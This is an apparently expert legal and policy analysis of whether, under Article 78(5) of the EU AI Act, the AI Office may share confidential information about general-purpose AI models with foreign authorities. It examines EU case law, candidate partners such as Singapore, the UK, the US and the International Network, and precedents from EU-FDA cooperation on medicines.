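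Both agreements prevent companies from relying on them directly in court. The British developer might still be able to do so, because Article 78(5) requires transfers to comply with trade agreements. In *Fediol* (70/87), the Court of Justice let an industry association rely on world trade rules because an EU regulation referred to them. But the Court has usually wanted a reference to specific provisions, and Article 78(5)'s wording, "relevant provisions of international and trade agreements", is very general. If that argument failed, the developer would have to persuade the British government to start a dispute.

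### Who can conclude an arrangement?

EU officials often use "arrangement" for a document that is not legally binding and "agreement" for one that is. The Act does not specify which kind it refers to. The Commission would need the Council's approval for either.

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the procedure for binding agreements, which can take years to complete. The Commission recommends opening negotiations, and the Council authorises them and later decides whether to sign and conclude the agreement. Parliament would also have to consent, because it makes laws jointly with the Council in the field the agreement would cover.

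The Commission tried to shorten the process in 1991, when it signed an agreement with the US government on competition cases. The two sides promised to notify each other of cases and exchange information. France sued, and the Commission argued that it could conclude the agreement as an administrative one because it already decided competition cases within the Community. In *France v Commission* (C-327/91), the Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1994, because the agreement bound the Community as a whole and the Commission's powers inside the Community did not change the Treaty's rules on who concludes agreements with other countries. The Court annulled the Commission's act, and the Commission had to get the agreement approved again in 1995, this time with the Council. The AI Office is in much the same position, since the Commission's exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose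 models does not entitle it to bind the EU to share files about them.

Even a non-binding document can require the Council's approval. After Croatia joined the EU in 2013, the Commission signed a non-binding text with Switzerland on a Swiss financial contribution to the new member. In *Council v Commission* (C-660/13, 2016), the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign because the Council had not approved the text first. Signing required a judgement about the EU's interests in its relations with Switzerland, and the Treaties give such policy decisions to the Council.

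The Commission would have a weak argument if it replied that the Council approved such arrangements in advance by adopting the AI Act. In the Swiss case, the Council had supported the negotiations, and the Court still required the Council's approval of the outcome. When the Council adopted Article 78(5), it did not know which countries would be involved or what they would promise. A stronger argument is that rules on handling files are more technical than a payment by Switzerland. That might work for a document on encryption standards, but choosing which governments may read leading AI companies' secrets is a political decision.

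Skipping the Council would be risky because any member state could challenge the arrangement, as France did. The Californian developer could also make the same objection if it sued to stop a transfer.

Paragraph 5 also lets member states conclude arrangements. The Commission could probably not rely on an arrangement made by Spain for its own transfers, but the Spanish market surveillance authority might use it. If the AI Office had sent that authority information about the Californian developer's model for the face-recognition case, the authority could perhaps pass it on to a foreign regulator. Article 78 does not clearly require the AI Office's consent, but the member states' general duty to cooperate loyally with the EU institutions should at least oblige the Spanish authority to ask for it.

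### What is an adequate level of confidentiality?

The Act does not define "adequate" or create a procedure for deciding whether a country meets the standard. The same word appears in the EU's rules on sending personal data abroad, where the Court of Justice interpreted it as protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU (*Schrems*, C-362/14, 2015). A court could apply this test to company secrets, but the Act does not require it to.

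At a minimum, the foreign officials should have a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs, and the foreign authority should protect the file at least as well as Article 78(2) requires of the AI Office. The arrangement should also forbid the authority from passing the file to other parts of its government, such as an intelligence service, because otherwise the Commission would in effect be giving the file to the whole government.

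The arrangement must *guarantee* this protection, which is difficult if a foreign law can override it. For example, the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public, but it gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress. A congressional committee could demand the Californian developer's report from an American agency and publish it, as the House judiciary committee did with the Commission's decision against X. The agency could promise to warn the Commission and to ask the committee to keep the report secret, but it could hardly promise that the committee would agree.

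The EU also cannot enforce a non-binding arrangement. The Commission could still argue that the other country's binding secrecy law provides the guarantee, and that the arrangement only applies that law to the EU's files. This argument is plausible when the foreign regulator is subject to a strict secrecy law and has a good record.

### Which foreign bodies are "regulatory authorities"?

Article 3 of the Act defines "market surveillance authority" and "national competent authority", but not "regulatory authority". In ordinary use, the term means a public body with legal power to supervise companies and make them follow rules. A broader reading would include any public body that does the same work as the AI Office, such as testing models, whatever its legal powers.

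Another EU law supports the ordinary meaning. The Cyber Resilience Act, which dates from the same year as the AI Act and covers the security of connected products, has a similar clause, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. It allows exchanges of sensitive information with "relevant authorities" of third countries. If the legislators had wanted the AI Act to cover every useful foreign body, they could have written "relevant" there too. This is not conclusive, because drafters often copy such clauses from older laws without much thought.

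The UK AI Security Institute is the most obvious partner for the AI Office, but it almost certainly fails the test. It examines advanced models before their release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model. They describe its present remit as that of a security research body. In September 2026, according to a Politico report they cite, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. A regulator could have ordered the developers to provide access, though an American company might not have put a British order ahead of a White House request.

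The institute's lack of legal powers would also make the AI Office's files valuable to it. If American developers stopped cooperating, the AI Office might have reports on their models that the institute could no longer get. The UK Parliament could solve the problem by giving the institute legal powers. Alternatively, the arrangement could name a British regulator as the recipient and allow it to consult the institute. The Commission would then have to treat the institute as a second recipient, and a court might find that the regulator was only passing information on to it.

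It is also unclear whether the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a regulatory authority. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that describes itself as non-regulatory, and it has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. A generous reading of the term would include CAISI because its work closely resembles an Article 92 evaluation, but the ordinary meaning excludes it. The Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, is clearly a regulatory authority. It would have a good claim to evidence that the Californian developer lied about its safeguards, but a poor claim to a description of how the model handles virus research.

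A 2025 Californian law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties. The attorney general more plausibly counts as a foreign authority that may receive confidential information, because the attorney general enforces rules against AI companies. The Office of Emergency Services is a doubtful case because it mainly receives reports.

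California is not a country, but Article 78(5) covers regulatory authorities "of third countries", which can reasonably include regional ones, since in a federal state these may be the only regulators of a subject. The required confidentiality arrangement is a bigger obstacle, because the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for other binding agreements with foreign powers. California could sign a non-binding text, which would still have to guarantee confidentiality. Alternatively, the federal government could conclude an arrangement that covers state agencies, though it would have little reason to do so if it disliked California's AI law.

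**The Cyberspace Administration of China** (CAC) easily passes the test. It writes rules for generative AI, requires many services to undergo a security assessment before launch, and can punish companies that disobey. However, it shares an office with a Communist Party commission, and Chinese law requires organisations to support intelligence work. The CAC would therefore fail on confidentiality, because an arrangement could hardly guarantee that the file would stay with the regulators.

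"Regulatory" is therefore a rather poor test for deciding which foreign bodies may receive information if the aim is to make models safer. The term covers the authority that EU governments would be least willing to trust with a Model Report, but not the British and American institutes, which are the two bodies best known for testing such models. The Commission might read the term broadly to include the institutes, but a provider that objected to a transfer would then have a strong argument in court.

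### What does Article 78(5) leave out?

The paragraph does not require the provider to consent to a transfer, or anyone to tell the provider about it. It also does not require the Commission to publish a list of transfers. Apart from requiring confidentiality, it does not limit what the foreign authority may do with the information. General EU law fills some of these gaps.

The courts have not treated professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty as giving the company a veto whenever a law permits a transfer between authorities.

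The best precedent on giving a company notice before disclosure is *SEP v Commission* (C-36/92 P, 1994). SEP, a Dutch electricity company, refused to give the Commission its contract to buy gas from Norway. The Commission would have had to pass a copy to the Dutch authorities, and the Dutch state part-owned SEP's main gas supplier. The Court of Justice held that SEP had to hand over the contract. But because SEP had claimed the contract contained business secrets, the Commission had to hear SEP, adopt a reasoned decision, and give SEP time to challenge that decision in court before sending the contract to the Dutch authorities.

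The Californian developer's case for notice would be even stronger than SEP's. In *SEP*, an EU regulation required the Commission to send copies, and the recipients were subject to EU secrecy rules. Article 78(5) only permits a transfer, and the recipient is outside the EU. The Commission could respond that a regulator is not a competitor, or that notice would ruin a secret investigation. Those arguments might justify delaying notice in a particular case, but not a practice of never telling providers. A sensible developer would state in the Model Report that its contents must be kept confidential from foreign governments too, because the Court relied on SEP having raised the point.

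Article 94 of the Act may add some protection. In the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, it gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. Under Article 18, authorities must state their reasons for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before taking it. It is unclear whether sending a file abroad counts as a "measure".

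The Commission can still give confidential information to a foreign authority when the information comes from a fining case. Article 9(1) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 forbids the disclosure of business secrets from such a case "unless otherwise provided for" in the AI Act, and Article 78(5) of the Act allows transfers to foreign authorities. It is unclear whether the one-week period for objections would apply to these transfers, because the Commission accepts that the information is secret and sends it in confidence.

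No general rule requires the Commission to publish its transfers of confidential information to foreign authorities. The EU normally publishes its binding international agreements, so the public would probably learn that such an agreement existed, but not which files the Commission had shared under it. A non-binding arrangement might not be published. A request for the accompanying letters would probably fail because of the exception for international relations.

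Limits on later use have to come almost entirely from the arrangement, because EU law does not bind a Japanese or American regulator. Without a clause restricting use, the regulator could keep the Model Report secret and still use it to fine the developer, refuse it a licence or plan an export ban. The developer would then have supplied evidence against itself in a foreign case by obeying EU law. Personal data are an exception, because Regulation 2018/1725 sets conditions for EU institutions that send such data to third countries. An incident report may name victims or employees, and the simplest solution is usually to remove the names.

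### Could the Commission use another legal basis?

Several other provisions mention cooperation with foreign authorities or the exchange of information, but none gives the Commission an easier way to send a Model Report abroad than Article 78(5).

| Legal basis | Does it cover files on models? | What does it permit? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 78(5) | Yes | Confidential transfers, if all its conditions are met |
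| Article 78(4) | Yes | Warnings, and exchanges that other law already allows |
| Article 35 of Regulation 2019/1020 | Probably not, only finished AI systems | Confidential transfers under an EU agreement |
| Agreements on classified information | Only classified parts | Secure handling of transfers that other law allows |
| Tasks of the AI Board and AI Office | Yes | Dialogue only |

Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights or obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". At first, this looks like the most promising basis for sharing information with a foreign authority. The phrase about cross-border cooperation is not in the 2022 drafts, but it is in the text that Algolia reproduces. If it covered cooperation with non-EU countries, the Commission might claim it could share files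 with any friendly government.

The paragraph preserves rights that exist elsewhere and does not create any, which counts against this reading. The reading would also make paragraph 5 pointless, because no authority would need to conclude an arrangement if it could share without one. The recital on confidentiality, on the European Commission's website, refers only to cooperation "on Union and national level", so the borders are most likely those between member states.

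A government can often act on a warning without seeing the evidence behind it. If the AI Office learned that criminals could use the model to disable hospital equipment, it could tell Japan which equipment was at risk and advise hospitals to disconnect it. The warning should leave out the method of attack and the developer's account of why the safeguard failed. The paragraph also preserves duties to provide information under the criminal law of the member states, but this does not cover a subpoena from an American prosecutor.

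Article 35 of Regulation 2019/1020 lets the Commission exchange information about product checks with foreign regulatory authorities under agreements that the EU has concluded. The agreements must be reciprocal and contain confidentiality rules that correspond to the EU's own. They would have to follow the procedure in Article 218 TFEU, so this route is, if anything, stricter than Article 78(5) of the AI Act.

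Article 35 probably does not cover general-purpose models either. Article 74(1) of the AI Act applies Regulation 2019/1020 to AI *systems*. For models, the Act incorporates particular provisions of that regulation, such as the procedural rights in Article 94, which would be unnecessary if the whole regulation already applied. The Commission could thus use Article 35 to share a file on the Californian developer's chatbot, but not one on the model behind it. Sharing even the chatbot file could be difficult, because the AI Office may use it only for the purposes of the AI Act, and a foreign regulator would want it for the purposes of its own law.

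The EU also has agreements with some countries on the protection of classified information. These agreements set out how each side marks, stores and transmits the other's secrets, but they do not oblige or entitle anyone to send a particular document. For a Model Report to be classified, the Commission would have to classify it, or parts of it, on the ground that disclosure could harm the interests of the EU or a member state. It is not enough that the report's author considers it sensitive. Classification would be reasonable for a detailed method of making a weapon, but hard to justify for a training budget.

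For classified passages, such an agreement might count as the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78(5) requires, since it binds the EU and a third country to secrecy. The Commission would still have to show that the transfer was necessary and that the recipient was a regulatory authority, and classifying the passages would not make CAISI one.

Article 66 of the Act gives the AI Board the tasks of contributing to "effective cooperation with the competent authorities of third countries" and advising the Commission on international AI matters. The Commission decision that created the AI Office in 2024 gives the Office similar tasks. These provisions assign work to officials but do not lift anyone's duty of secrecy. AI Office staff can compare testing methods with the British institute, discuss published system cards or explain how they read the Code of Practice. They can also mention that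 several companies have trouble detecting stolen models, as long as nobody can work out which companies they mean. This condition can be hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers.

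## Which foreign authorities have an agreement with the EU that would allow it?

No foreign authority appears to have had a confidentiality arrangement with the EU covering general-purpose AI models by early December 2026. One web search and two news searches for an arrangement under Article 78(5) found nothing. They did not cover the Council's document register or the Commission's answers to parliamentary questions, which might mention a text that the news did not report. The searches could easily have missed a non-binding text signed by officials, but a binding agreement would be hard to overlook.

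The timing makes an unannounced arrangement less likely. The AI Office could not demand documents about models until August 2026, and its small staff has been busy with requests to companies since then. In early October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Virkkunen had called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations and promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. She might have said this even with a sharing arrangement in place, but the arrangement would have been an obvious achievement to mention.

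Member states can also conclude arrangements with foreign authorities. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) maps European cooperation with 12 countries and finds that France, Germany and Poland were the most active in bilateral AI diplomacy. India, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had signed the most agreements with individual member states. None of these agreements is known to guarantee confidentiality for information about models, and a member state would have little such information to share anyway, because the Commission supervises the models.

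Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of the EU's market law to them, and the EU adopted the AI Act as a law with EEA relevance. Once the Act is part of the EEA Agreement, their authorities will apply it themselves and Article 78 will bind them. Those authorities could then get information about a model for their own cases without a confidentiality arrangement, much as the Spanish market surveillance authority can. It is unclear whether the Act had become part of the agreement by December 2026.

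### Singapore

The AI Office's closest formal tie to a foreign testing body is with Singapore. On 20 November 2024, the Commission's digital department and Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety. MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) lists six areas of cooperation: information exchange, tools and benchmarks, technical standards, research, discussion of new trends, and joint testing of general-purpose models. The tests are meant to examine what the models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose.

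The published summary does not mention confidential information or company files, although the cooperation it describes sounds like the kind a foreign government would want. The parties are to exchange expertise and best practice on subjects such as governance, technical tools and evaluation. The exchange may also include universities, think tanks and enterprises. Some of those enterprises might compete with the Californian developer, so this would be an odd place to discuss its Model Report.

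The summary also does not state whether the arrangement is binding, but its form makes that very unlikely. Roberto Viola, director-general of the digital department, signed for the EU, and the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) attributes the text to the "Commission services", meaning the Commission's civil servants. There is no sign that the Council concluded it as a binding agreement.

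A non-binding text might still satisfy Article 78(5) if it guaranteed confidentiality. Administrative arrangements sometimes include a promise by each side to protect what the other marks as confidential, and the full text of this one may too. But officials signed this arrangement nine months before Article 78 began to apply and before the Code of Practice existed, so they are very unlikely to have had Model Reports in mind.

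Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, is also a problematic recipient because it is not a regulator. The other Singaporean participant, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is a better candidate because it regulates telecoms and media, but Singapore has no general AI law for it to enforce against model developers.

Joint testing doesn't always require the developer's consent or a confidentiality arrangement. Suppose the AI Office and the Singaporean institute want to know whether the Californian developer's safeguards work as well in Malay as in English. They can both test the version that any customer can buy and compare scores without revealing anything the developer told the Office in confidence. But if the Office used its Article 92 powers to test a version with the safeguards switched off, it would need the developer's consent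 or a confidentiality arrangement before showing Singapore the results.

### Japan, South Korea and Canada

The EU has Digital Partnerships with Japan and South Korea, both from 2022, and with Singapore and Canada, both from 2023. They are political frameworks rather than binding treaties. Ministers meet to discuss subjects such as computer chips, online platforms and mobile networks. According to Blablová and colleagues, EU institutions also cooperate with these countries on AI through the partnerships.

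None of the partnerships is known to guarantee confidentiality for company files or provide for joint tests of models. Singapore already had a Digital Partnership when it signed a separate arrangement on testing, which suggests that the partnerships are too general for this purpose. In December 2025 the EU and Canada added a memorandum on AI, but it mainly concerns AI adoption, computing infrastructure and research.

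Of the three countries, South Korea has the strongest case for having a "regulatory authority". Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and lets the science ministry investigate and fine companies. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation, so a Japanese body would probably have to qualify through other powers, such as consumer protection. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute does research and testing. If the Commission wanted to try Article 78(5) with a partner that clearly passes the "regulatory" test and has no large AI industry competing with that of the Californian developer's home country, South Korea would be a sensible choice.

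### The UK, the US, India and China

The EU and the UK plan to launch a digital partnership in 2027. Their leaders announced it after a summit on 20 November 2026 and promised to work together "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". That phrase probably means neither side must adopt the other's rules, which would not rule out exchanging files. Shepherd (2026, *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*) reports that the partnership could cover AI safety, quantum computing, digital wallets and secure connectivity, but that the two sides have not settled its structure.

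If the partnership resembles the earlier ones, it will be non-binding and will not allow transfers by itself. The negotiators could add a confidentiality annex, though they would still have to deal with the AI Security Institute's lack of regulatory powers. The EU-UK trade agreement, with its clause on source code, will stay in place. The Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) records that both sides reviewed the agreement and consider that it "functions effectively".

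Cooperation with the US has declined. The two sides used to discuss AI in the Trade and Technology Council, which last met in April 2024 and is no longer active, according to Blablová and colleagues. At that meeting they announced a dialogue, mainly for scientific exchange, between the AI Office and the American institute that later became CAISI. An older administrative arrangement, from January 2023, covers joint research on subjects such as extreme weather and electricity grids, and officials said at the time that each side would keep its own data at home. The Commission said in April 2026 that it was discussing a new dialogue with Washington on digital technologies and markets. None of these texts is known to cover confidential information about models.

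India and the EU have had a Trade and Technology Council since 2022. In February 2025 they agreed that the AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, should exchange information on open research questions. That wording fits scientific discussion much better than the sharing of a company's safety documents.

Blablová and colleagues do not include China in their summary of the EU institutions' AI partnerships. EU and Chinese officials have discussed AI as part of a broader digital dialogue, and they share some information about unsafe consumer products, but no known text between the two sides covers AI models.

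The EU's next binding treaty with a chapter on AI may well be with the United Arab Emirates. The two have been negotiating a Strategic Partnership Agreement since December 2025, which would cover AI among other areas. A confidentiality clause in that agreement would avoid the legal doubts about a text signed only by the Commission, but there is no sign that the negotiators plan to include one.

The EU also has binding agreements on classified information with the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, among others, but these agreements could protect only the classified parts of a Model Report.

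### The International Network

The EU is also a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. France is therefore represented both directly and through the EU. China and India are not members.

MSP Channel's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that the governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024 wanted to use the network to share information about models' limitations, capabilities and risks, and to monitor safety incidents. However, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the Seoul statement set no specific goals or mechanisms and only listed what cooperation "may include".

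The network started work in San Francisco that November. The mission statement by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, describes the members as technical organisations. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* lists the four areas of work as research, testing practices, the interpretation of results and wider participation. Incident monitoring is not among them. The members renamed the network in December 2025, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the UK became its coordinator.

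The joint tests show what members exchange in practice. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one exercise in which members checked whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and the EU took part. The testers used two models, ten languages and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Because the models were open-weight, no participant needed confidential information from a developer.

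The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another exercise, which tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU again took part. This time the testers included some closed models, but they took their tasks from public benchmarks and were more interested in problems with the test methods than in the models' scores.

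The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), came out in July 2026 for outside evaluators. It covers automated tests of language models, in which software grades the answers, and explains how to choose a benchmark, write the code, record the results and find mistakes. It advises evaluators to set aside 20–30% of the questions for the final score and not look at them while adjusting their prompts. A footnote refers to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so the guidance may influence how the AI Office judges the tests in a Model Report.

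The document leaves out deliberate attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and most questions specific to agents. A Model Report is likely to be most sensitive on these subjects. The document also has no procedure for sending company information between members. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) adds that companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting where the members discussed this work. The next guidance should cover agents more fully.

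The Canadian institute, a member of the network, has suggested going further. Its blog post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer. The institute proposes that results documenting how to bypass a model's safeguards could go securely to governmental members of the network. The proposal does not create a channel for such results or a duty to keep them secret.

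If AI Office staff used the public version of the model to find a way past the Californian developer's safeguards, they could reasonably argue that the method is not the developer's secret, because it is their own work. They would still have to protect public security when passing it on. If they found the method in the Model Report instead, the Canadian proposal would not help them, because it was made in a blog post and does not change Article 78.

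As far as the public record shows, the members exchange methods and the results of shared tests, not company secrets. In principle they could go further, because Article 78(5), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows "bilateral or multilateral" arrangements, so several members could sign one together. But the network includes many institutes that are not regulators, and American support would be uncertain. NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, describes the work as measurement science and says CAISI will use the discussions to advocate for US interests (NIST, 2026).

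The Commission would probably need a new legal basis to send a Model Report to a new international body. Article 78(5) allows transfers to authorities of third countries but does not mention international organisations, whereas the EU's rules on personal data expressly cover both. A treaty could supply that basis, because agreements concluded by the EU rank above its regulations. In the October newsletter, Uuk reported that the EU had backed a call, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. In late November, Uuk wrote that the EU was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

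### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and it had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). Countries outside Europe can also join, and Canada, Japan and Israel are among those that have signed (Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

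Article 25 of the convention requires the parties to exchange relevant and useful information, "as appropriate", about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes risks arising in research or the private sector, so it could cover an incident involving the Californian developer's model. However, each party decides what is appropriate, and the article does not name the authorities that should receive the information or require them to keep it secret. It even encourages the parties to involve outside groups and countries that have not joined the convention.

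The convention is therefore not a confidentiality arrangement. Once it is in force, however, the Commission could cite Article 25 as a reason why a transfer to Canada was necessary, provided that the EU and Canada were both parties and the Commission had a separate confidentiality arrangement with Canada.

The convention had probably not entered into force by early December 2026. According to an encyclopedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, followed by at least three months' wait. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. To enter into force by 1 December, the convention would have needed the fifth ratification by the end of August. But the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), which announced a conference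 on 7 September, singled out the EU's ratification as a milestone and did not report that the convention was about to enter into force.

### How the UK and Canada share information

A text between the UK and Canada comes closer to what Article 78(5) was meant to allow. On 13 October 2026, the two governments renewed their AI security partnership, which dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises a stronger focus on sharing information about "frontier AI risks and capabilities", whereas the Singapore arrangement refers to expertise and best practice. The UK and Canada will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

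The more important difference is the channel for sharing information. The UK and Canada will improve their arrangements, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence services have shared secrets for decades. Their officials already have secure networks and common rules for handling sensitive documents. Neither the EU nor any of its member states belongs to the group.

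The announcement does not mention trade secrets, though, or state that the partnership is binding. The British institute cannot demand access to an unreleased model, so its terms with the developer probably determine what it may tell its Canadian counterpart about the model. Sharing "capabilities" could mean handing over detailed test results or giving a general warning that the latest models have become better at hacking.

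Britain's agreement with Norway is more explicit about its legal effect. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, provides for sharing knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, but expressly creates no rights or obligations. A similar text with the EU would let officials talk more often without releasing the AI Office from its confidentiality duties under Article 78.

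### The partners compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The last two rows are British agreements, included for comparison.

| Partner | Instrument | Binding? | Confidential model information covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Administrative arrangement on AI safety (2024) | Almost certainly not | No known provision; covers expertise and joint tests |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada | Digital Partnerships (2022–2023) | No | No known provision |
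| UK | Digital partnership planned for 2027 | Not settled | Not settled; may cover AI safety |
| US | Trade and Technology Council (inactive); new dialogue under discussion | No | No known provision |
| India | Trade and Technology Council (2022) | No | No known provision; covers research questions |
| China | No AI instrument known | – | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Strategic Partnership Agreement, under negotiation | Yes, if concluded | Unknown |
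| US, UK, Canada, Australia and others | Agreements on classified information | Yes | Only classified passages |
| Members of the International Network | Mission statement (2024) and joint tests | No | No known provision; covers methods and shared tests |
| Parties to the Council of Europe convention | Article 25 | Yes, once in force | General duty to exchange information, with no guarantee of secrecy |
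| *UK and Canada* | AI security partnership (renewed 2026) | Not stated | Covers risks and capabilities; company secrets not mentioned |
| *UK and Norway* | Joint statement of intent (2026) | No | Covers knowledge of capabilities and risks; company secrets not mentioned |

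## How have similar sharing powers worked in other EU laws?

Article 78(5) of the AI Act adapts a clause from the EU's earlier rules on medical devices. No authority is known to have used the AI version, but European officials have exchanged company secrets with foreign regulators in other fields for more than 20 years. They have shared most freely on medicines, under strict limits in competition cases, and fairly little on consumer products and online platforms.

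### The clause in other laws

The shortest version is Article 109(4) of the Medical Devices Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which requires only a confidentiality arrangement. The companion regulation on laboratory tests, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), repeats the clause word for word. The Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), has a longer version, which was already in the Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022).

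| Law | What authorities may exchange | With whom | Conditions besides an arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Devices Regulation, Article 109(4) | Confidential information | Regulatory authorities | None |
| In vitro diagnostics regulation, Article 102(4) | Confidential information | Regulatory authorities | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 63(4) | Sensitive information | Relevant authorities | Necessity; adequate protection |
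| AI Act, Article 78(5) | Confidential information | Regulatory authorities | Necessity; trade agreements; adequate confidentiality |

The AI Act therefore has the most conditions. The term "regulatory authorities" fits AI safety institutes badly but makes sense for medical devices, because many countries have an agency that approves them and can take them off the market. The AI Act's drafters probably took the term from the medical device rules. There is no experience with the Cyber Resilience Act's clause yet because it applies only from 11 December 2027, according to Hannes Snellman.

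On 11 November 2016, before the regulation on devices existed, the head of the Commission's industry department signed a statement promising to protect non-public information that the FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration) sends to the Commission about devices and cosmetics. The statement, which the FDA published, creates no legal obligations. It protects only American files, whereas Article 78(5) would require the foreign authority to promise to protect European ones. For medicines, promises exist in both directions.

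### Medicines

The Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) signed their first confidentiality arrangement with the US FDA on 12 September 2003, according to the EMA's *20 years EU/US collaboration on medicines regulation* (2023). The agencies exchange unredacted information on applications to sell medicines, planned studies in children, side effects and factory inspections, as the EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements* explains. Since 2009, each agency has also posted officials to the other's offices. By 2023, their specialists were meeting regularly in 31 groups on subjects such as cancer.

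For the first 14 years, the FDA could not send complete inspection reports, because they often describe the equipment and processes a company uses to make its drugs. The US and the EU had planned to rely on each other's inspections since 1998, when they signed a mutual recognition agreement, but they never fully implemented the part on medicines. According to PharmTech, this was mainly because they disagreed about how far to protect commercial information and because the FDA doubted that every national inspectorate in the EU was competent. The second problem became more serious when ten countries joined the EU in 2004.

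In 2012, Congress passed a law that allows the FDA to share some trade secrets with foreign regulators (RAPS's *FDA and EMA Progressing Toward Mutual Recognition*, 2017). Building trust then took years. US and European teams began auditing each other's supervision in May 2014 (European Medicines Agency's *European and US regulators agree on mutual recognition*), and FDA staff observed 14 audits of European inspectorates, starting with Sweden's (RAPS, 2017). The two sides reached agreement in March 2017, and on 23 August they announced the commitment that lets the FDA share full inspection reports, including trade secrets (European Medicines Agency's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections*, 2017).

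Even then the FDA assessed the member states one by one. It recognised the first group on 1 November 2017 and the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement. It finished its assessments for veterinary medicines only on 29 May 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). Both sides had a practical reason to persist. Pharmaceutical Executive reports that the FDA inspected about 400 drug operations in the EU in 2016 and only 5% of the inspections led to its most serious classification. It could therefore have used many of those inspectors elsewhere.

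The 2017 commitment consists of two matching statements. In the EU's statement, which the FDA publishes, the Commission's health department and the EMA accept these terms:

- The FDA sends trade secrets only on request and at its own discretion.
- The EU side certifies that it has the legal authority to obtain such inspection information by other means, and will use it only for civil, administrative regulation.
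- It may pass trade secrets to a national regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA.
- If somebody requests a document under the EU's access rules, it will rely in good faith on any exception that applies.
- It will warn the FDA if a court or parliament demands the information, as far as this does not harm the inquiry.

The third term made the commitment much less useful at first. The FDA clarified that it had to sign an agreement with each EU country before unredacted reports could go there (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*).

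The American statement is the closest existing precedent for an arrangement under Article 78(5). The FDA promises not to publish information it receives without the owner's written permission or confirmation from the EU side that the information is no longer secret. If Congress or a court orders disclosure, the FDA will warn the EU and try to keep the information from the public, but it does not promise to refuse the order. The statement creates no legal obligations. Article 78(5) requires a guarantee of confidentiality, which the medical devices clause does not, so the AI Office could not safely reuse the FDA's medicines statement for AI models.

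The head of a Commission department signed the EU's statement, which does not mention the Council's approval. No member state is known to have objected, even though the Court of Justice had annulled the Commission's signature of a non-binding text with Switzerland a year earlier because the Council had not approved it. This practice gives some support to the view that rules on handling files are a technical matter, though nobody has tested it in court.

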